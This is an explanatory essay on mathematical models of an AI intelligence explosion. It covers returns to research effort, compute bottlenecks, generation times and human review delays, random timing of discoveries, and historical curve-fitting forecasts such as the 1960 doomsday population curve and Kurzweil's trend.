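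The step from E to kA is exact only if A measures how efficiently a trained model runs. Many gains instead reduce the compute needed for training, which lets a company train more capable agents on the same chips. Chan and colleagues have to assume that this added capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for the returns to research effort. Both quantities have a threshold of 1 and are nearly equal when β is close to 1, so they are easy to confuse. But when λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the returns to research effort are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

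### An example on each side of the threshold

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39, and they start from software efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months. That is a growth rate g of about 0.154 a month. When λ exceeds β, the solution of the equation goes to infinity at

t = 1 / ((λ − β) · g)

which here is 1 / (0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through the same case and find that the first doubling takes 3.9 months. It takes less than 4.5 because growth is already speeding up along the way. Each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

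With λ lowered to 0.80 and the other inputs unchanged, r is about 0.79, and each doubling takes about 16 percent longer than the last.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 4.8 months |
| First five doublings | 12.3 months | 22.5 months | 33 months |
| First ten doublings | 15.5 months | 45 months | 102 months |
| Reaches infinity | 16.7 months | Never | Never |

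The three cases differ by less than a month at the first doubling and by more than seven years at the tenth. The times also scale with the initial doubling time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, puts the current doubling time at about six months, which would delay the blow-up from 16.7 months to 22.

If r is below 1, progress can't accelerate, but it can still be fast. If full automation immediately made research ten times faster, every time in the table would shrink to a tenth, and the first ten doublings would take about ten months even with r at 0.79. A large jump is conceivable, since Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than present systems. Nobody knows how much faster research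 would go with that many. But a thousandfold improvement in ten months would cause serious problems for society whether or not the pace was slowing down.

### Why nobody expects infinity

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A would become infinite. Researchers expect the equation to stop describing reality before the blow-up date. Chan and colleagues give two reasons. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many agents are available, and hardware has a maximum speed. Software must also eventually approach physical limits, and r will fall below 1 when it does.

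Most of the absurdity is at the end of the curve. In the example, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting level at about month 15, when the software is about 370 times better than at the start. The rest of the rise to infinity takes seven weeks. Even if we ignore those weeks, we still have to decide whether the first fifteen months are plausible.

Growth can keep accelerating forever while A stays finite on every date, as in Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A. The standard equation can't produce this pattern, because it makes growth proportional to a fixed power of A, and any power above 1 makes A infinite within a finite time. A fixed delay between rounds of improvement also prevents this.

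### How researchers estimate r

When effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for some time, the simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If a field's workforce grows by 20 percent a year and its software's efficiency grows by 24 percent a year, r is about 1.2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and develop statistical methods that also give a range of uncertainty.

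Effort is harder to measure. For chess programs, a researcher could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow far faster than the broad one. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses the number of published papers as a stand-in for the number of researchers. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) collects estimates from several other kinds of software, along with two broader judgments about AI.

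| Software | Estimate of r | Range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | | Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | | Forethought |
| Problem solvers | 3.5 | | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software, by Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Forethought |
| AI software, by Eth and Davidson | | 0.5 to 2 | Forethought |

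Ho and Whitfill also studied computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their central estimates for those fields were above 1 too, but both ranges extended below it, in one case to 0.38.

Counting papers misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for instance, commonly use residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's computing budget and staff since late 2022. The budget grew about 3.7-fold a year and the staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, those figures imply an r slightly below 1. The true value may be higher, because OpenAI also draws on academic research, where people and chips have probably increased more slowly.

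A central guess slightly above 1 seems reasonable, but the evidence is much too weak to exclude values on the other side.

### Why λ comes out above 1

A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

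Ho and Whitfill agree that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic. They attribute this to the data, which include only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year record. An average rate helps pin down the ratio of λ to β but constrains each number only weakly. Halving both would leave r unchanged and fit the long-run trend just as well. So the estimate gives no good reason to think that researchers have stopped duplicating work. Growth in computing power may also have inflated λ, since the equation has no term for chips and their contribution is therefore counted as the researchers'.

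This problem affects the date of the blow-up but not the threshold, because the ratio r alone determines whether growth accelerates. If r stays at 1.39 and λ falls to 1, the blow-up moves from 16.7 months to about 23. If λ falls to 0.5, which means a lot of duplication, it moves to about 47.

### Whether past data carry over

The equation was designed for whole economies, where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort might grow a thousandfold in a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation puts no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

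The data also come from a period when computing power was growing very quickly. Some software improvements help only at large scale, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Past estimates of r may therefore be too high, because they may count progress that wouldn't have happened on a fixed stock of chips as the result of research alone.

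Other omissions push the estimate the opposite way. Most studies ignore improvements made after pre-training, and most treat better AI as equivalent to more AI. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world, and Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If intelligence matters that much, software that makes agents smarter contributes more to research than the equation assumes. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an r calculated from intelligence could be lower. Ord accordingly describes the standard model as a model of a labour explosion, not really of an intelligence explosion.

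Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical statistics and should run experiments. One proposal is to randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover.

### Experiments need computing power

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that adding AI agents doesn't add chips. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, so a million agents sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

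Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists often write research input F as

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is computing power for experiments, L is labour, γ is the weight on computing power and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. They usually report the result as σ = 1/(1−ρ), the elasticity of substitution. A σ above 1 means that enough extra labour can make up for missing chips. With σ below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping.

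Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what an explosion would require in each case if computing power stays fixed. Here are their conditions rewritten in terms of r and β:

| Substitution | Condition for an explosion | The example with r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | Explodes |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−γ) · r > 1 | Doesn't explode if γ is two thirds, since 1.39 / 3 = 0.46 |
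| σ below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find | Doesn't explode |

The last condition is very demanding. If ideas became easier to find as software improved, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Even the middle case is unfavorable to an explosion, since Ho and Whitfill calculate that it would put all their estimates below 1.

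Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought far more computing power per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But frontier models were growing at the same time. If researchers need experiments close to the size of those models, each useful experiment became more expensive, and σ comes out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

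Both results come from the same 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. They based this on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The study helps show what the disagreement is about, but it barely favours one answer over the other.

Whether an explosion occurs depends largely on whether experiments must grow along with the newest models. If tests on a model of fixed ability remain informative, better software reduces the compute each test needs, so a company that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many agents and twice as many tests. The condition for an explosion is then r > 1 again, whatever σ is. But if useful tests must be a fixed fraction of the size of the newest model, a company that gets more from its chips will also train a larger model, and the number of tests it can run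 stays the same.

Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI agents could look for better methods of extrapolation. They regard the question as unsettled.

Even with a bottleneck, research could accelerate a lot. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83). With equal weights on chips and labour, unlimited labour could raise research input by at most 2⁵, or 32 times, and the paper puts the maximum speed-up at about thirtyfold. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days, at least until ideas became harder to find. Most people living through this would probably call it an explosion, even though progress would never be singular.

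### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's first reason for doubting the growth assumptions is that good research ideas tend to become harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite evidence of this from computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where sustaining the same rate of progress has required substantially more research labour. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings.

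The first point is correct, but the equation already includes it. With β at 1.01, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage gain from a given amount of effort, and the example still explodes because effort grows faster than that gain shrinks. Thorstad's conclusion requires ideas to get harder to find quickly enough to outweigh the extra researchers. Computer chips are the standard example of a field where progress takes ever more people, yet Forethought puts the recent r for chip technology at about 5, which means that chips improved much faster than research effort grew, counting all research inputs and not only labour.

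Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer, because greater efficiency may not lead to greater ability. Software that is a thousand times as efficient might run a thousand times as many agents without producing one that can solve a problem the old agents couldn't.

### While people still do part of the work

So far we have assumed that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find a threshold that also applies while people still do some of it. They trace every path by which better software leads to further improvements, multiply the strengths of the links along each path, and add up the results. If the total exceeds 1, acceleration can sustain itself without growth in human labour or training compute. Under full automation the total is (1−β) + λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

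The economists measure the capability of present systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been increasing. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

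The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and that keeping up the pace of progress already takes exponentially more resources. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues, although their figures put the loop within a factor of two of the threshold. If the threshold is 15 percent, a loop as weak as Naam describes would return only 1.5 to 3 percent a point.

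Both sides' arguments depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research. Engineers' reports of this are unreliable, and even Anthropic believes its staff overestimate the effect, which makes Naam's lower figure more believable than it first appears. But his calculation uses the best current data, and the strength of the loop can change as AI takes over more of the work. A loop that is far too weak in 2026 could still cross the threshold for an explosion after a few more years of automation.

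### Several loops at once

The growth equation covers only the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a network in which advances in one kind of research, such as software or chip design, help the others. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if none could alone.

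In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, which produces a singularity within six years. They find that this result holds even if some tasks resist automation, provided that automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. The 5 percent figure is surprising because it suggests that the rest of the economy would need very little automation to contribute. However, the simulation is simple and assumes the full automation of software research, which is one of the main points in dispute. The singularity is also a mathematical one, so the six years are better read as a sign of strong feedback loops in the model than as a predicted date.

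Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a "recursive reproduction number", by which a small gain in AI's research ability either grows or dies out over successive development cycles. The number works like the one for an infectious disease, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. It is

R = χa / h

where a is how much a gain in ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that potential which survives the whole development process, and h is how quickly further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes h as σ, which has nothing to do with substitution.) In the growth equation with full automation and no losses, χa equals λ and h equals β, so R is simply r.

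People affect R through the fraction χ. Suppose each step up in ability could make research 30 percent more productive, but half the benefit is lost while results wait for human review. Suppose also that each step makes further progress 20 percent harder. R is then 15/20, or 0.75, and gains die out. If the company automates its reviews without letting in more mistakes, and 80 percent of the benefit now gets through, R rises to 24/20, or 1.2. R has then crossed the threshold without a smarter model, even though managers might have automated the reviews just to clear a backlog.

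AI developers might not notice for some time that R, the measure of this feedback, has passed 1. Burtsev shows that acceleration is hard to distinguish from ordinary fast progress when R is only just above 1, and that progress can also be very fast with R below 1 if a company spends enough on chips and staff. R can later fall back below 1 as a line of research runs out of ideas.

Companies can also cross the threshold together. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so an advance at one makes research at another more productive. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each also gets 0.4 from the other's advances. Together, their reproduction number is 1.1. Each company could correctly find that its own feedback loop was too weak to sustain an explosion, and carry on automating.

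## How long each round of improvement takes

The growth equation treats AI software as improving continuously. In practice, research goes in rounds, because a better model can't help build the next one until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Growth can be singular, meaning that modelled capability becomes infinite at a finite date, only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

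### Generation time and doubling time

Doubling time is the more familiar measure, but it combines the length of a round with the size of its gain. If round n takes a time Tₙ and raises capability from Aₙ₋₁ to Aₙ, the doubling time is

Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ / Aₙ₋₁)

A one-month round that doubles capability and a two-month round that quadruples it both have a doubling time of one month.

The two measures can move far apart. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every round takes three months and squares capability, starting from 2.

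| Month | Capability | Doubling time in the round just finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | |
| 3 | 4 | 3 months |
| 6 | 16 | 6 weeks |
| 9 | 256 | about 3 weeks |
| 12 | 65,536 | about 11 days |

A year later, capability would be a 78-digit number. The doubling time approaches zero, but there is no singularity, because each year has only four rounds, and each round adds a finite amount.

A shrinking doubling time is a sign of faster-than-exponential growth, but not of singular growth. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Its capability would never become infinite, even if that pattern continued forever.

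### Ord's theorem

Write ΔAₙ for the gain in round n. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when

ΣTₙ < ∞ and ΣΔAₙ = ∞

The lengths of all the rounds have to add up to a finite time, while the gains have to add up to more than any finite amount. The proof is short:

1. If the lengths add up to an infinite time, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so capability is still finite on that date.
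2. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability can't rise by more than that total, however many rounds there are.
3. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time, and their gains carry capability past every finite level.

Ord calls the requirement on the lengths the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps. The condition is demanding. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds don't shrink fast enough, because the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. They only just shrink fast enough if round n takes 1/n^1.01 years. The requirement on the gains is much weaker, since the gains can stay the same size or even shrink slowly.

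Ord compares a process that fails the Zeno condition with one that meets it. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability has more than 600 digits after 25 months, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, which rises by about 69 units in the first fifty years and becomes infinite after about a century. Over the next two years, the first process would be far more worrying, even though it has no singularity.

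### Rounds that keep getting shorter

The simplest example of singular growth is a toy model that Ord draws from the work of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning. Suppose AI takes over the research that makes computers faster. Every doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time in years is

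2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

and computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half. The twentieth would take two minutes, in which somebody would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used continuous equations instead of rounds:

dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = a · c

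Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and AI, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, R is the rate of spending on AI, and a is a constant. Spending enlarges the community, and a larger community makes computing cheaper more quickly. Solomonoff chose the value of a so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years while people work alone. Once AI makes up half the community, the doubling time falls to two years.

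In this model, c becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much AI as the whole human community. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21.5 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from the feedback. Solomonoff calculated that hardware might be cheap enough to start the process around 2025. He thought infinity was "a bit high" as a prediction, but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years after it started.

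Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, asked how much of this speed-up a singularity needs. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that growth is only exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but singular if it rises with the square of knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, examined growth rates between these two. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^p, any p above 1 produces a singularity, which comes at time 1 if p is 2 and at time 100 if p is 1.01. Growth at the rate x(1 + log x) is not singular, but growth at the rate x(1 + log x)^2 is.

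The same boundary appears in a model where improvement happens in rounds. Suppose the first round takes two years and the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first. About 80 rounds then finish within ten years and about 12,000 within twenty, but the number finished by any date is finite. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many rounds finish within about 3.3 years.

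*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) argues against economists who reject every equation in which knowledge becomes infinite. The argument seems right, but it doesn't help anyone choose an equation. Ord points out that measurements of AI progress are far too rough to locate a real system near a border as fine as Moravec's.

### What an approval step does

If a person has to approve every round before the next one starts, and approval always takes at least a certain amount of time, the generation time can't fall below that amount. This makes singular growth impossible, though growth can still be very fast.

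Suppose each round doubles the AI's capability. The AI's own part of the first round takes ten weeks, and its part of each later round takes half as long as the one before because the AI works twice as fast. People then review the result of each round. The table shows the effect of reviews of different lengths.

| Length of each review | Improvement in the first year | Improvement per year after that | Singular? |
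|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 16-fold | about 90-fold | No |
| 2 weeks | about 65,000-fold | about 67 million-fold | No |
| 1 week | about 4 billion-fold | about 10¹⁵-fold | No |
| 2 weeks at first, then half as long each round | No limit | | Yes, after 24 weeks |

These numbers are invented, and real gains would probably run into other limits first. But they show that a fixed review period does not guarantee slow progress. With two-week reviews, people would still approve every new system, and by the second year they would be approving 26 a year, each twice as capable as the last.

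If a company shortens its reviews from two weeks to one, it doubles the number of rounds in a year and so squares the yearly improvement factor, even though the change may look like a modest gain in efficiency. If it instead hands the reviews to AI, they speed up along with everything else, as in the last row, and rounds no longer have a minimum length.

The pace becomes steady in the first three rows because each round brings the same proportional gain. If later rounds brought larger gains, as in the squaring example, growth would keep accelerating despite the reviews.

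Even without people, each round of improvement would probably still take some minimum time. Ord notes that an AI might redesign its own harness in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to produce a better model, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick rounds change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so improvements from them alone would soon run out. Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start at the exponential pace set by human researchers, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a much faster exponential pace, and finally level off as capability nears a ceiling.

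Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in July 2026, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He still thinks it could be dangerous, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

### Which rounds have to wait

Li and colleagues reach a similar result about delays without dividing research into rounds. They take the growth equation and assume that an improvement adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay D, for example because developers need that long to deploy it:

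dA/dt = c · A(t)^(1−β) · (k · A(t−D))^λ

With any delay above zero, A never becomes infinite, however large the returns to research effort are. During any period of length D, the AI doing the research is AI that existed when the period began. A finite amount of AI can do only a finite amount of work, so A is still finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

Growth is still extremely fast when r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved by 20 doublings at some late date would have improved by about 40 doublings 6.4 months later, and by about 80 after another 6.4 months. With a one-month delay, the logarithm would double about every 2.1 months.

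The proof works only if all the feedback passes through the delay, and human approval may not cover all of it. A company might require people to approve each newly trained model but let its agents rewrite their own tools at any time. The agents' changes would then feed back into research without approval, so the approval step would set no minimum length for those rounds.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research has a related gap, because research continues with the previous model. Amodei calls such a wait "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor, but to work like one it would have to slow research with the old model too. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and supposes that a takeoff lasts for six more generations of Claude. If research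 stopped during every wait, six waits would add 84 days. Because research continues, Gould and Bostock find a delay of only 37 days before superintelligence.

In Burtsev's model, whether feedback can sustain itself depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next round, not on the delay, which only affects how soon anyone can see the result. A company with a slow review that lets every improvement through can therefore be above the threshold for self-sustaining growth while its progress looks ordinary for longer. As research speeds up, however, the delay takes up a larger share of each round and becomes the main limit on the pace.

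### When improvements arrive at random

The growth equation gives a single time to the singularity, 16.7 months in the example with r at 1.39. Because real discoveries don't arrive on schedule, Li and colleagues keep the same average pace but let improvements arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies the quality of the software by a fixed amount, and better software makes the next one likely to come sooner. Their model has no delay between finding an improvement and using it.

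Whether a singularity comes still depends only on whether r is above 1, but its date now depends on chance and on how large each improvement is.

| Size of each improvement | Average date | 5 to 95 percent range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7 percent |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14 percent |
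| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20 percent |

If each improvement raises the software's quality by 1 percent, doubling that quality takes about 70 improvements, so lucky and unlucky waits nearly cancel out. If each improvement doubles the quality, the first four waits make up about two thirds of the expected total waiting time, so one slow early discovery can postpone the date by many months, and a few early successes can bring it forward by as much.

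Li and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement in AI research, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. They also show that if every improvement takes even a week to deploy, the model no longer has a date at which capability becomes infinite, so a forecaster has to estimate when AI will reach a specified level instead.

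### Why the date stays uncertain

In this model, the uncertainty in a forecast shrinks as the event approaches when measured in months, but not as a share of the time remaining. Each improvement speeds up all the later ones by the same factor, so the remaining process is always a faster copy of the whole.

If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time remaining is always about 4.2 times the current average wait for the next improvement, with a 5 to 95 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. For example, when the average wait is one month, the singularity is about two to seven months away. Observers can learn more about r and the other inputs as they watch, but the timing of future discoveries would still be random even if they knew those inputs perfectly.

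This makes it risky to wait for a clearer date before preparing. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95 percent chance of finishing in time. It would have to start while the average wait was at least 5.6 months. In the example, the average wait is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would already be too late.

Uncertainty about the inputs can change the estimated wait greatly, because the wait is inversely proportional to the gap between λ and β. In the original example, a gap of 0.39 gave a wait of 16.7 months. A gap of 0.039 would give about 14 years, and a gap of 0.0039 about 139 years.

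Suppose a forecaster doesn't know the gap but thinks very small positive values are about equally likely. A gap between 0.0039 and 0.039 is then ten times as likely as one between 0.00039 and 0.0039, but the waits are a tenth as long, so the two ranges add the same amount to the average wait. Infinitely many such ranges, each a tenth the size of the last, lie between 0.039 and zero. The average wait is therefore infinite, even if the forecaster is sure the gap is positive and the singularity will come.

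The average wait can be infinite even when the event is likely to happen soon. Li and colleagues show this with an estimate of r whose 90 percent range runs from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives about a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. In the cases where r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, about 15 percent of waits are longer than five years, and about 7 percent are longer than ten. For a distribution like this, the median and the chance of an early date are more useful than the average, which depends almost entirely on cases where growth barely accelerates.

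## Dates from fitting curves to past growth

The returns to research effort are too uncertain for the growth equation to give a useful date by itself. An older method avoids this problem by leaving out AI research. The forecaster takes a long record of human population or economic output, fits an ever-steeper curve to it, and reads off the year when the curve becomes vertical. The best-known date from this method, Friday 13 November 2026, has passed, and the world's population is only a little over 8 billion.

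### The doomsday curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. In most models of animal populations, crowding slows growth. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, supposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. Their formula is

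N = K / τ^k

where N is world population, τ is the number of years left until the critical date, and K and k are constants. The best fit gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and a critical date of 2026.87, with an error of 5.5 years either way. That decimal falls in mid-November, and they chose Friday the 13th.

With k so close to 1, population roughly doubles each time the time left before the critical date halves. The formula gives 2.8 billion people in 1960, 179 billion a year before that date, and about 2 trillion a month before it. The doomsday date was partly a joke, but the curve fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7 percent.

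Von Foerster and colleagues added that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured those errors against the date from their own fit, so the shrinking errors show only that the estimate had stabilized, not that it had become more accurate.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The economist Michael Kremer later gave the curve an economic explanation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, reasons as follows:

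1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at a percentage rate g · p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people. Population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence level, so it grows at 1/(1−α) times the rate of technology, where α measures how strongly output rises with labour.
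3. Together, these give (dp/dt)/p = g · p / (1−α).

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate, which is the 1960 curve with k equal to 1. The long-run record roughly fits this. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600.

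Kremer also tested the mechanism separately from the curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is also the order of their land areas, and so probably of their starting populations. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 120. Five regions are a small sample, but this is better evidence for the mechanism than another well-fitting curve would be.

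### How population left the curve

Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. Yet the total stayed above the formula's curve for another quarter of a century. The formula gives 3.3 billion people for 1970, but there were already 3.7 billion. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the critical date. By 2000 it had fallen below, with about 6.1 billion people against the formula's 6.9 billion. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was accurate long after the growth rate, which the formula assumes keeps rising, had begun to fall.

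Kremer's fuller model explains the failure. Technology eventually advanced faster than population could grow, so incomes rose above subsistence. At higher incomes people have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and they invest more in education. The extra output from new ideas then raised living standards instead of increasing the population.

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a population-control mechanism that would cut families to just over two children. Average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). On Kremer's account, families made most of that change for their own reasons. Nobody had directed the earlier acceleration in population growth either, so it is a historical example of the accumulated case.

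### How far the date moves

The critical date depends heavily on the exponent. In the 1960 formula, the growth rate is proportional to population raised to the power 1/k, or 1.01. Kremer estimated this power four times, using different end dates and weightings, and warned readers not to trust the results too far. The table shows the 1960 curve recalculated with each estimate, keeping the curve's populations for the years 0 and 1958 unchanged.

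| Growth rate rises with population to the power | Critical year |
|---|---|
| 0.91 | 2056 |
| 1.01 (the 1960 fit) | 2026 |
| 1.03 | 2022 |
| 1.22 | 1991 |
| 1.43 | 1974 |

A fit to all 24 estimates would rule out the more extreme rows, because those curves do not match the populations in between. Even so, changing the exponent by a tenth moves the date by decades.

The date also depends on the period chosen. In the next table, k is still 0.99, and the curve passes through two of the population estimates that Kremer lists.

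| Estimates used | Critical year |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1960 | 2073 |
| 1500 and 1960 | 2033 |
| 1800 and 1960 | 2026 |
| 1950 and 1960 | 2009 |
| 1980 and 1990 | 2039 |

The first row is so late because Kremer's source puts the population in the year 1 at 170 million, while the 1960 curve gives about 95 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The demographers behind many of the early figures wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One database that Roodman uses puts the uncertainty for the year 1 at plus or minus 75 percent.

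On this curve, the time remaining is always 0.99 divided by the current growth rate, so the critical year moves later when growth slows. Growth was about 1 percent in 2020, which puts the critical year at about 2119 (last row).

### Kurzweil's trend

The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates technology instead of population. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. Sandberg describes two feedback loops in this "law". Each generation of technology helps build the next, and technologies that become more cost-effective attract more money, so the growth rate increases. When one method, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limit, another replaces it.

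According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil's curve fitting leads him to expect an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029. By 2045 he expects the Singularity, his term for a billionfold increase in effective intelligence as people merge with machines.

But Kurzweil's preferred curve never becomes vertical. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and judges that the trends match a double exponential, in which the growth rate rises exponentially. His extra growth term has the form W log W, where W is knowledge. Ord uses the same form as an example of growth that accelerates forever without becoming infinite.

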